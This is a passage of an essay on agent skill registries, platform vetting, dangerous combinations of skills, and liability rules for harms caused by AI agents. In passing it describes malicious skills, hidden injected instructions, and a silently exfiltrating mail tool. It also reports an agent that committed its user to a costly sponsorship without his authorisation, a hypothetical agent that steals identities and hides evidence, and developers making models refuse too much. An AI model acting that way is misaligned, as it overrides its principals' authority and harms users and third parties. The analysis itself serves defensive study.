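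Catalini and colleagues add that each firm's checking produces tools and knowledge about safety that also help others, which gives firms another reason to check too little. They also expect the supply of experts to shrink, because people learn to check work by first doing the routine tasks that agents are taking over.

The argument about incentives is convincing and is essentially the stopping formula with a small *s*. I am less sure that the gap between automation and verification has to keep growing. Not all unchecked work is a problem. If the mistake in the example cost $500 instead of $50,000, a $5 check would prevent an expected loss of only 50 cents, so skipping it would be best for everyone.

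Some results are also much easier to check than to produce. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example and accept that better monitoring and records could make other work easier to check. An office assistant has some easy cases too, since a simple rule can stop payroll files from leaving the company.

Sampling weakens the argument further, because a random sample measures the average failure rate just as precisely when people can verify only a small share of the work. In the model, that share matters a great deal and shrinks as agents do more. Sampling can't, however, catch individual mistakes in the runs outside the sample.

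The most important objection is that AI can do the checking, at a cost that falls along with the cost of automation. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the agent it checks, so firms would feel safer than they are. They assume this effect is large but don't measure it. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of failures. Only 1% get past both if their misses are independent, but the second checker adds nothing if both miss the same failures. A firm can find out where its checkers fall between these extremes by planting a few hundred known failures and counting how many get past both.

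## How platforms vet components and limit combinations

A platform can check a skill once for everyone who installs it, so firms don't each have to pay for the same check. The platform also controls which components deployers can find, so it can keep harmful ones out. But it has a strong commercial reason to let most components in.

### Why platforms want more components

Each new component gives deployers another reason to use a platform, and each new deployer gives authors another reason to publish there. Economists call this a cross-side network effect. With 100 deployers and 50 components, there are 5,000 possible matches, and doubling both gives 20,000.

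OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) describes the appeal for users, who can order groceries or search for an apartment without leaving the conversation. When GitHub launched its registry, it argued that the registry would help developers who were tired of publishing the same MCP server in several places and answering the same setup questions each time.

Vetting costs money, delays authors and shortens the catalogue. The platform may earn nothing directly from the components it lists. Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ* says that listing in its directory will always be free, so the return presumably comes from people who pay for Claude because it connects to many tools.

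### What a platform gains by blocking a harmful author

Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that connects users with two types of seller, safe and harmful. Harmful sellers gain more from each transaction, but the harm they cause exceeds that gain. Events happen in this order:

1. The platform sets a fee per transaction and decides how hard to look for harmful sellers.
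2. Sellers, who know which type they are, decide whether to join.
3. The platform blocks the harmful sellers it detects.
4. The remaining sellers deal with users, and some users suffer harm.
5. Victims sue the seller and the platform for whatever the law allows.

Suppose, for example, that an author gains $4 from each installation of a safe skill and $6 from each installation of a harmful one, perhaps by skipping safety work. Each installation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1,000 loss if the skill is safe and a 1 in 50 chance if it is harmful. The expected harm per installation is therefore $1 for the safe skill and $20 for the harmful one.

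Suppose also that the authors have no money, so victims can't collect anything from them. The platform charges $4, the most a safe author will pay. Harmful authors pay it too and keep $2. If the platform isn't liable, blocking a harmful installation costs it $4 in fees and gains it nothing, so it doesn't look for harmful authors. Yet each block would make society $14 better off, because it would prevent $20 of harm and give up $6 of gain.

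If the platform has to pay the full $1,000 for each loss, a harmful installation brings in $4 and costs it $20 in expected damages. Blocking one gains the platform $16 but gains society only $14, because the harmful author loses the $2 they would have kept. The platform ignores that loss, so it spends too much on screening. Under the formula in Hua and Spier, the best liability in this example is $900 per loss, which makes the platform's gain from each block equal to society's $14.

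The reduction from $1,000 to $900 comes from counting a harmful author's profit as a benefit to society. That seems fair for a careless hobbyist but hard to defend for someone who distributes malware. If the $2 doesn't count, full liability is right.

Fees can help keep harmful authors off a platform when authors can pay part of the damage. Suppose victims can collect $200 from the author. Expected damages then reduce a harmful author's gain by $4 and a safe author's by 20 cents, so a safe author can afford a fee of $3.80 and a harmful one only $2. If one author in ten is harmful, the platform earns more by charging nine safe authors $3.80 than by charging all ten $2. The higher fee keeps harmful authors away even if the platform does no screening and faces no liability.

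A free directory gives up that option, although it could charge a non-refundable application fee instead. If authors are penniless and each can expect one installation, a fee just under $4 would deter harmful authors as long as the platform caught more than a third of them. It would also deter the many authors who give their agent skills away.

### When reputation is enough

So far the users have been bystanders, like the employees on the salary list, but deployers choose what to install. Hua and Spier extend their model to buyers who can refuse a product. These buyers pay less when they expect more harm, so a platform that lets in harmful sellers loses revenue. Free skills have no price to reduce, but deployers who expect harm can install fewer of them or switch platforms.

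If buyers can see how carefully the platform screens and they take all the harm into account, platform liability is unnecessary and may cause too much screening. The case for liability gets stronger as more of the harm falls on other people. With the numbers from the example and authors who can't pay, the best platform liability for a $1,000 loss is:

| Share of the harm deployers consider | Best platform liability |
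|---|---|
| None | $900 |
| Half | $800 |
| 80% | $500 |
| 90% or more | $0 |

These amounts assume that deployers can see how much screening the platform does. If they can't, the platform can screen less without immediately losing customers. The best liability is then about $890 even when deployers consider all the harm, assuming that a tenth of authors are harmful and the ideal amount of screening catches half of them. Publishing audit results can therefore be very valuable, provided they accurately reflect the screening done.

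Bad publicity can push a platform to improve its vetting, as it did in ClawHub's first months. In early February 2026, the security company Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the skills it had analysed from the first few weeks carried malicious code. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, the February findings prompted ClawHub to add two screening systems, but by then harmful skills had been on offer for weeks.

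Reputation also works only if users know what went wrong. Hua and Spier note that reviews can be fake, sellers can manipulate their ratings, and users may fear retaliation for complaining. With agents, a firm may also be unable to trace a leaked salary list to a particular skill, so the skill keeps its good reviews. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, conclude that economics doesn't justify broadly shielding platforms from liability, partly because automated monitoring is now feasible.

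### What stricter screening can cost

Liability also affects sellers who have done nothing wrong. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2026) studies a platform that takes a percentage of each sale. Some sellers on it develop new products and others copy them. Some copies infringe the original seller's rights, and liability makes the platform remove more of these.

Removing a copy helps the original seller by reducing competition, but it also makes the marketplace less attractive to buyers. Suppose the original seller earns $10 from each of 1,000 buyers, and removing a copy raises this to $12. If 100 buyers leave, the seller's income rises from $10,000 to $10,800. If 200 leave, it falls to $9,600, and fewer sellers will find it worthwhile to develop something new. Jeon and colleagues find that the platform's commission can rise or fall. When liability reduces innovation,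 the platform, both kinds of seller and the buyers are all worse off.

Buyers in this model know they are buying a copy, and the copy doesn't harm them, so the result has little relevance to skills that steal passwords. It is more relevant to the many near-duplicates in skill catalogues, where a strict platform might remove useful variants along with low-effort copies.

Screening can also block safe sellers by mistake. Each mistake costs the platform some revenue, which weakens its incentive to screen. Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability is then at least as high as it would be without such mistakes. That may not help the author of a harmless skill with 50 users. If a platform spent $200 reviewing each skill and charged the author, many free skills would probably disappear.

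### What agent platforms checked in 2026

The official MCP registry mainly checks who is publishing. Authors must prove they control the name they publish under, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain, and the Model Context Protocol project leaves code scanning to others. The project's *Moderation Policy* says the maintainers will remove malware, spam and illegal content, but tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* are stricter, requiring authors to verify their identity as a person or a business before they can publish.

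Identity checks are useful because one account can do a lot of damage. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, analysed 314 skills from a single ClawHub user who consistently used them to deliver malware. Banning a verified publisher removes all their skills at once and makes it harder for them to return under another name. Identity checks don't prevent a verified author from writing a careless skill.

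Many platforms also scan the components themselves. ClawHub's *Security Audits* describes scanning skills with VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own system, ClawScan. The audits mainly check whether a skill's stated purpose fits its contents and the access it requests. A skill that publishes posts may get a "Review" label and a medium risk level only because it can act through the user's account.

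The skills.sh catalogue uses three outside security companies to scan its skills. They had more than 60,000 to scan, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. The catalogue hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and warns anyone who opens their pages directly.

Scans still miss some harmful skills. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub hadn't blocked, and ClawHub's operators deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. One gave financial advice that steered users towards products with referral links so the publisher could profit, which a malware scanner is unlikely to flag. Unit 42's parent company sells security products, and five finds aren't enough to establish what share of harmful skills got through.

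Anthropic gives third-party MCP servers a "Community" label after an automatic scan, and a "Verified" label only after its reviewers have tested each of the server's tools. It warns that even this review "isn't a security audit". Anthropic also excludes some kinds of software, including tools that transfer money, unless it has given written permission. This rule prevents some of the most expensive mistakes without anyone having to judge how well a payment tool works.

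Approval can quickly go out of date, so OpenAI regularly compares each server's tools with the versions it has published. It holds back new or changed tools until they pass automated checks. But the tools run on the author's server, where changes to the code take effect before any scan can find them. A mail tool could keep its approved description and start copying every message somewhere else.

Docker, a company that packages software to run in isolated containers, ties servers in its catalogue to exact versions of their source code. A nightly job looks for newer versions and records each proposed update so people can inspect it. This process would prevent many silent updates, but it can't control a remote service that a server contacts.

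OpenAI's process is the closest to a phone app store's. The author submits a working product with test cases, waits for a review with no promised date and can appeal a rejection. A large company can afford to review skills one at a time. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 85,130 skills in the largest crawl of ClawHub would take about 21,300 hours, or 12 staff-years. Reviewing their 3.6 billion pairs at the same rate would take about 500,000 staff-years.

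Wang and colleagues cite an automated analysis that also checked phone apps in combination, covering 13 million pairs among 11,996 Android apps. Combinations of apps are easier to check than combinations of skills because Android controls communication between apps according to fixed rules and what each app declares. With skills, a language model determines what passes from one to another, and the result can change with the wording of a request.

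### Checking the whole set at installation

Platform reviews mostly look at one component at a time. In OpenAI's continuous review, for example, each tool can pass independently of the others. Anthropic comes closer to checking combinations, because its policy forbids descriptions that confuse or conflict with other software in its directories. That should help an agent choose the right tool, but it wouldn't stop the office assistant from correctly using an approved mail skill to send out a file that an approved payroll skill had correctly produced.

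A platform can't review every possible set in advance, but at installation it can find out which skills the deployer already has. Wang and colleagues propose a check for that moment, based on their list of eight capabilities and ten dangerous combinations:

1. The checker lists every capability the installed skills already give the agent.
2. It adds the capabilities of the new skill.
3. It looks for dangerous combinations that are now complete but weren't before.
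4. It blocks the installation if any of these is critical, warns the user if there are only less serious ones, and otherwise allows it.

A second mode compares the new skill with each installed skill and lists the pairs that are dangerous together, with the evidence for each. Either mode takes less than a millisecond, so the check adds almost no delay.

Deciding what to do with the warnings is harder. Twenty skills chosen at random from those that passed the individual check would produce about 42 flagged pairs, but only about eight would be real risks at the rate measured earlier. A user who sees 42 warnings may well start to ignore them. The first mode gives fewer warnings because it warns only the first time each of the ten combinations becomes complete as the user adds skills.

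But the quieter mode could miss the risk to the salary list. Suppose the mail skill can read files, in order to attach them, and can also send data out. The checker warns the firm about this combination when it installs the mail skill. The payroll skill adds only the ability to read files, which the agent already has, so the checker raises no new warning. The second mode doesn't flag the pair either, because the mail skill alone has both abilities.

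Blocking would also stop some ordinary skills. The list classifies access to stored passwords combined with network access as critical, but a mail skill may well need both, and the firm would then have to override the checker from the start.

Checking where data goes while the agent works would be more precise. Wang and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation when data moves from a skill that reads files to an unrelated skill with network access. They also describe systems that attach permission limits to the data, so that passing it through more tools can only tighten the limits. If the payroll file may not leave the company, a summary of it may not leave either. Both methods would probably stop the salary list, but they require a harness that can follow data from one skill to the next.

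### Allowing fewer combinations

Another approach is to offer deployers fewer combinations, most simply through an approved list. OpenAI's *App security whitepaper* says that administrators can disable apps or restrict them by employee role. A short list keeps the number of pairs small enough to test, as in the earlier example of a firm that approves only fifty skills.

A platform or vendor can also name a few supported configurations that it has tested as complete agents. For example, it might sell one package for mail, another for accounts and a third for travel. At the earlier price of $7,360 per configuration, testing all three would cost $22,080. A customer who adds a skill to one of these packages has an agent that the vendor hasn't tested.

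Permission limits reduce what each configuration can do, though not the number of configurations. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) explains that a skill can normally use every permission the user has given the agent. If the user has approved running commands, editing files and using the network, an invoice-formatting skill can do all three. Some formats also let a skill list tools that count as approved while it is active, so it can skip the approval step for those tools. A safer harness would give the invoice skill access only to the invoice folder.

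Isolation goes further by preventing groups of skills from affecting one another. The office assistant's 20 skills have 1,048,576 on/off combinations and 190 pairs. If the firm divides them into four fully isolated groups of five, each group has 2^5 = 32 combinations and 10 pairs. The firm can test each group separately, so it adds the numbers instead of multiplying them, for a total of 128 combinations and 40 pairs. Any connection between groups undoes part of this:

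| Arrangement | Combinations to test | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 skills together | 1,048,576 | 190 |
| Four isolated groups of five | 128 | 40 |
| Same, but two groups share a folder | 1,088 | 65 |
| Same, but all four groups are connected | 1,048,576 | 190 |

The counts are for one model and harness. Three shared folders, each linking one group to the next, are enough to connect all four groups.

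The drawback of this reduction is that 150 of the 190 pairs of skills can no longer work together. If the mail and calendar skills are in different groups, for example, the assistant can't turn an emailed invitation into an appointment. The firm can put skills that belong together in the same group, but useful pairs are often risky ones. The salary list got out when the assistant read a file and emailed it, which is also a normal office task.

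People will work around isolation when it gets in their way. An employee might copy a summary from the payroll group and paste it into the mail group, along with any malicious instruction hidden in the text. Shared memory or a shared login can also connect groups. If every group uses the same model, even perfect isolation between skills doesn't protect against a fault in that model, such as the date errors in the simulated bank.

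A narrow connection is a reasonable compromise. If the mail group can pass the calendar group only a date, a time and a room number, an attacker has very little space to insert instructions. The assistant can make appointments again, although it will lose anything in the invitation that doesn't fit those three fields.

### Open and curated registries

An open registry lets almost anyone publish, while a curated one admits only components its operator has approved. In ClawHub's first weeks, about one in six of the skills Bitdefender analyzed was malicious, which is the strongest evidence for curation. Scanners have since improved vetting, but harmful skills still got through.

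Curation also makes it possible to test combinations. A catalogue of 500 skills has 124,750 pairs. If each test includes ten skills, covering every pair takes at least 2,773 tests. At 100 runs per test and $1.84 per run, a large platform could afford the total of about $510,000 for one model and harness. The same plan for all of ClawHub would cost about $15 billion.

One argument for open registries is that outsiders can inspect them. Wang and colleagues could measure risky pairs because they could download 1,520 skills, and Unit 42 found its five harmful skills on a public marketplace. Problems in a closed catalogue may be just as common but harder for anyone except the operator to find. Open registries also serve people with unusual needs, since reviewers for a closed catalogue may never spend time on a skill for 50 users.

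A curator also has power over authors. Anthropic can refuse or remove any listing for any reason without liability to its author, and the main pages of OpenAI's directory show only plugins that OpenAI selects. A platform can use this power against malware, but it could also use it against competitors. Hua and Spier mention some evidence that platforms steer users towards their own products. Anthropic says its directory has one review process for everyone and no preferred connectors.

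The official MCP registry tries to combine open publishing with curation. Model Context Protocol's *Introducing the MCP Registry* describes an open central list from which marketplaces and firms build their own curated or private versions. A hospital could approve thirty servers while a hobbyist browses thousands. Developers would need to publish each server only once.

This works only if someone vets the components. The Model Context Protocol project says it largely relies on the package registries that host the code, or on curated registries such as GitHub's, for more thorough moderation. But GitHub plans to have self-published servers in the community registry appear automatically in its own registry. Unless GitHub adds its own check, a server could reach GitHub's users without a thorough review by either registry.

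## How liability rules change the incentive to test

Someone harmed by a component can sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives people a reason to test beforehand. The strength of that reason depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a party pays whenever it caused the harm, while under negligence it pays only if it also took too little care.

### Care and activity

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares the two rules with a small model. Someone spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises

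*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays both parts of this sum and so chooses the best level. Under negligence, the court uses that level as its standard, and the injurer pays for the harm only if they fall short of it. The cheapest choice is to meet the standard exactly, which costs only *x*.

Suppose a firm can pay $15,000 to test its AI office assistant, and the test would cut the expected loss to other people from $40,000 to $8,000.

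| Rule | Firm's cost without the check | Firm's cost with the check |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $15,000 |
| Negligence | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Strict liability | $40,000 | $23,000 |

The firm buys the check under either liability rule, but under negligence the victims bear the remaining $8,000. If the assistant is worth $18,000 to the firm, the firm will use it under negligence, even though the total cost to the firm and the victims is $23,000. Under strict liability, the firm would bear that full cost and so would not use the assistant. Shavell describes this as a difference in activity, meaning how much people do something rather than how carefully they do it.

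For an agent, activity includes how many tasks the firm hands over and how many skills it switches on. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ignore such choices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worthwhile or a lighter car would have been enough. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that releasing a product with too much remaining risk can itself be negligent, as courts have held for drugs. Courts could plausibly apply that reasoning to a dangerous model, but they seem less likely to examine a firm's decision to switch on one more skill.

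### Naming the missing test

A court applying strict liability needs to know only what harm occurred and who caused it, while a court applying negligence must also decide how much care was reasonable. When an agent has 12,582,912 possible configurations, every firm has skipped millions of tests, and after an accident, skipping one of them will look like an obvious mistake.

Suppose one of the assistant's 190 pairs of skills will cause a $20,000 loss, and nobody knows which. Running one pair 100 times costs $184 at the earlier average price. Before the accident, that test has a 1 in 190 chance of covering the harmful pair, so it is worth about $105, which is less than it costs. After the accident, when the harmful pair is known, the firm seems to have risked $20,000 to save $184.

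American courts often use the Learned Hand test. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes it as finding negligence only when prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. Under that test, it was reasonable not to test the pair. The same is true of each of the other 189 pairs, so a firm could test nothing and still seem careful.

A court can avoid this problem by judging the firm's testing method instead of a single missing test. Eight configurations can cover all 190 pairs in one model and harness, and testing them costs 8 × $184 = $1,472. This testing prevents the whole $20,000 loss if the tasks exercise every pair and reveal the fault. A firm that did no comparable testing was therefore careless, whichever pair turned out to be faulty.

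No such standard exists yet. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have struggled to say what reasonable care means even for ordinary software. A standard based on testing pairs of components would also excuse firms from looking for faults that appear only when three are combined.

Shavell points out that, more generally, a court can't include in its standard any care it can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A court could calculate pair coverage from a list of tested configurations, but it would struggle to tell whether anyone had read the results properly. A firm that only wanted to avoid liability could run the right configurations on trivial tasks.

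Cases in which a company ignored a warning are easier to judge. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares AI developers with a tugboat operator who failed to acquire the means of knowing about a danger. The paper says a developer's position is weaker if it ignored warning signs. A deployer that dismissed a scanner's warning about a pair of skills would be in a similar position.

Ramakrishnan suggests letting a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, so the victim doesn't have to identify the missing precaution. Emailing salaries to a customer would probably count as a clear malfunction. But when several parties supplied the agent's parts, the jury can't tell from the malfunction alone which of them was careless.

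The victim also has to show that better care would have prevented the harm. If a pair of skills leaks data once in a thousand runs, 100 test runs have only a 9.5% chance of revealing the leak. A firm that skipped those runs owes nothing under the usual more-likely-than-not standard, because they probably wouldn't have prevented the harm.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would block a whole class of plausible claims. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, in which a doctor pays for the patient's lost chance of avoiding harm. For a $50,000 leak, the firm would then pay 9.5%, or about $4,800. That gives the firm the right incentive, because its expected payment equals the loss the test would have prevented.

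### What strict liability leaves unsolved

Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to identify a test the firm should have run. Because the firm pays for every loss, it will look for the best tests itself, using information no court has. The loss it weighs in the earlier stopping formula is therefore the full loss, so it does the best amount of testing.

But strict liability on one party can make another careless. Suppose skill authors must pay for all the damage their skills cause, including damage to the deployer's own files. A firm could spend $300 to set up a safer mail skill and reduce the expected damage by $2,000. If the author will pay for the damage anyway, the firm saves $300 by choosing the riskier skill. In Shavell's model, fully compensated victims take no care.

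The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, which frees the injurer from paying if the victim was careless. This gives the deployer a reason to choose its components well. However, the court then has to decide whether the deployer's combination of components was reasonable, which is much the same question that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

Testing also creates evidence, and if a firm finds a fault and does nothing, its own records can help a victim win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives companies a reason not to look for problems under either negligence or strict liability. A careful testing record can still help a firm defend itself under negligence, but it is no defence under strict liability.

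### A check that nobody buys

The salary list leaked because a firm combined two skills, probably written by different authors. Suppose the two authors and the firm would each pay a third of any loss, and any of them could buy the $15,000 check. The check reduces the expected loss by $32,000, which saves each party $10,667. That is less than the check's price, so none of them will buy it alone, although together they would be $17,000 better off. A party would buy the check alone only if it bore at least about 47% of the loss.

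Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyses this kind of free riding among people who produce something together. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* gives the model's main condition, which is that only the team's total output is observable and the members' shares must add up to exactly that total. For accidents, the equivalent is that the parties' payments add up to the loss. To make the right choice, each of the three would have to bear the whole of every extra dollar of loss, but then they would pay three dollars in total for each extra dollar lost.

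Holmstrom's solution is to have an outsider run a scheme in which the parties' total payments don't have to equal the loss. For example, each of the three could pay the full loss, with one payment going to the victims and two to the outsider. Each party would then gain $32,000 from the check and would be willing to buy it alone. But even after the check, the three would together pay an expected $24,000 for $8,000 of expected harm, which could drive useful skills off the market, and the outsider would profit from accidents.

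Three parties can usually solve the problem with a contract. If each contributes $5,000 to the check, each comes out $5,667 ahead. Two of them could also buy it without the third for $7,500 each, so each has a reason to hold out and hope the others pay. But they have so much to gain that they will probably reach a deal.

Bargaining is harder among thousands of authors. Suppose 1,000 authors each bear a thousandth of the same loss. Each would gain $32 from the check and contribute $15, leaving $17, so the deal fails if negotiating costs more than $17 per author. Each author can also refuse to contribute and expect the check to go ahead anyway, since one missing contribution makes almost no difference. Someone who writes a mail skill also doesn't know which of the tens of thousands of other skills a stranger will install beside it.

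Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, reach a similar conclusion about workplaces. When an employer can see only a team's joint output, small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones.

### People who can't pay

Liability has little effect on someone who is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one because they can't lose more than they have.

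Suppose a hobbyist could spend an evening, worth $500 to them, on a check that cuts the chance of a $50,000 leak from 10% to 2%. The check would prevent $4,000 in expected harm. But if the hobbyist has only $2,000 to pay damages, the check would reduce their expected liability by just $160 under strict liability and $200 under negligence, so they would skip it under either rule.

With $6,000 in assets, the same author would skip the check under strict liability, where it saves $480, but do it under negligence, where it saves $600. Negligence has the stronger effect because taking proper care removes the liability instead of making it less likely. However, this result assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, as paid test runs do, strict liability leads to more care than negligence.

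Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show the total costs.

| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
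| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but a developer under strict liability would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would push the developer towards the better programmes. This works if the court requires the advanced programme, because complying would cost the developer $50 million, less than the $60 million it would face if it kept the basic programme and was found negligent. If the court requires the comprehensive programme, the developer would rather keep the basic one and accept liability for negligence.

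One remedy is to require minimum assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep people with few assets out of activities that are worth doing. The rules could exclude most hobbyists who give skills away. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care only when the insurer can observe that care.

An author may also be impossible to find. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this problem from insolvency. If victims can trace only one in ten wealthy but anonymous authors, courts could in principle restore the incentive to test by multiplying damages by ten. Larger damages give no added incentive to an author with no money. The identity checks that some platforms run make authors easier to trace, but don't solve the problem of authors who can't pay.

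Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full amount from any one responsible party, who can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose the two skill authors in the earlier example have no money. If each party owes only its own third, the firm still gains just $10,667 from the check, so it doesn't buy it, and victims recover a third of their losses. Under joint and several liability, the firm bears the whole loss, so it gains $32,000 from the check and buys it.

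If the authors could pay, the firm could recover two-thirds of the loss from them, and the check would again be worth only $10,667 to the firm. Authors with no money also have no reason to be careful under joint liability. If only the model developer has money, it may have to pay for harm caused by a combination it never saw.

Juries may assign some of the blame to the software. In a mock data-loss case in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 37.1% of responses assigned some fault to the AI system. One participant assigned it 35% of the fault but added that the system could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to. An AI system has no money, so if each party pays only its own share of the damages, the victim can't recover the share assigned to the AI.

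### Strict liability for model developers

Weil favours placing final responsibility on model developers. Customers can leave a company whose agents harm them, but third parties have no such leverage, and AI companies are best placed to find new precautions. He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, covering conduct by an AI system that would be a tort (a civil wrong) if a human did it. The developer would be liable if neither the user nor any intermediary that fine-tuned or scaffolded the model had intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

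In Weil's example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. An innocent user couldn't have prevented this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer failed to take.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) goes further and compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which stays dangerous however careful people are. If the law treated advanced AI the same way, a model's host and its user could be jointly liable, and juries wouldn't have to interpret cutting-edge research. American courts usually reserve strict liability for dangerous activities that are also uncommon, and AI agents may soon be too common to qualify. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues against that limit.

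Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer can't foresee everything other people will build. Suppose a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. If the original developer had to pay, it might stop supplying models for such work. Courts have refused to hold makers of sound parts strictly liable for other companies' defective products, partly because nobody could insure against every hazard of every product.

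Ramakrishnan also argues that a developer would be liable for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, so it might make its models refuse too many useful requests. To correct this, Weil would subsidise the beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's incentive to block a particular risky request.

SB 358 answers part of the objection, because the developer wouldn't pay for conduct that a deployer could have foreseen. It's less clear what would happen if two skills together caused an unforeseeable fault. The developer can't test every combination, but it can choose to sell its model only within its own harness, with a short list of approved skills. Strict liability might therefore make agents safer mainly by reducing the number of agents people can choose from.

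### Liability for the party that chose the combination

The deployer is often the only party that knows which components are in use and what they are for. If it bears the whole loss, it will buy the $15,000 check without having to negotiate with anyone. It also has a reason to leave out skills it doesn't need.

Even a small liability can change which harness a deployer should choose. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compared a minimal harness with versions that add planning or control over which results the agent releases. On high-risk tasks, one fuller version succeeded less often than the minimal harness and cost more to run. With each success worth $20, it became the better choice once the deployer had to pay about $1.84 for each wrong result released. This figure excludes the costs of integration, maintenance and human review, so the real threshold would be higher.

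The strongest argument against deployer liability is that deployers may not understand what they are combining. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users may not know about limitations that others found earlier in the supply chain. Small deployers may also lack the assets to pay damages.

Herbosch argues that a user's responsibility should depend on how well they can make an informed decision. A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should bear some of the blame, while a passenger in a self-driving car shouldn't. Developers would have to warn users about known risks, although Herbosch accepts that complex systems are hard to explain fully.

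By the same reasoning, a firm that assembles twenty skills from a public catalogue should bear more of the loss than one that buys a tested package and does not modify it. Both may know little about the components, but the first could have used fewer of them.

Some scholars would reach a similar result by treating the deployer like an employer, who has to pay when an employee commits a tort at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort. Courts would therefore first have to decide whether an AI agent can commit one.

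### Liability for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

A third approach places the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Herbosch thinks this will generally be the developer, who controls the training data, design and safeguards. *Delegation Rights* (2026) divides responsibility according to who can prevent or control each risk. The agent's provider would be liable for actions outside the agent's authority, the platform for carelessness in basic security, and the account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings.

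This approach works well when one party can prevent the harm alone, which Shavell identifies as its underlying assumption. Faults between components often violate that assumption. Either skill author, the harness's author or the firm might have prevented the salary leak, and the cheapest fix may become clear only afterwards. If the two skill authors and the firm each expect a one-in-three chance that a court will hold them liable, the check is again worth only $10,667 to each, so none of them buys it.

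Courts or legislators could reduce the uncertainty by announcing in advance who will be presumed liable for which failures. For example, they could presume that a skill's author is liable for what the skill does alone, the harness's author for a failure of the harness's permissions, and the deployer for faults that appear only in combination. Abraham and Sharkey similarly argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different AI harms need different rules.

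*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes using an agent's log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one reported case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A log could show whether he had approved that kind of spending or whether the agent had never asked.

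A court can't tell from a log whether a different skill or harness would have prevented the mistake, so it may still need to rerun the task with one component changed. The agent's provider also has a reason not to keep a log it expects to be incriminating, so *Delegation Rights* would make the provider responsible for failing to keep required logs.

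## What law and contracts say when a combination fails

Real legal systems mix these approaches, and what a victim can recover depends on the country, the kind of loss and the parties' contracts.

The first case is the salary list that the office assistant emailed to a customer. In the second, a home user's agent has skills from two small software companies. One skill shrinks photos and moves the originals to a temporary folder. The other frees disk space by emptying temporary folders. Both skills work as described, but together they destroy the originals of ten years of family photos.

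### Europe's new product liability law

The main European law on such losses is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage that their defective products cause. EU countries must apply it from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products that reach the market after that date, but a correction changed the date to 8 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

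Older products stay under the old rules. A small update to a skill doesn't change that, but a substantial modification makes it a new product from the day of the update. If a skill changes every few weeks, it may be hard to tell whether the old rules still apply.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. The table combines Reed Smith's August count with later news from Germany and Austria, reported by Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

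| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
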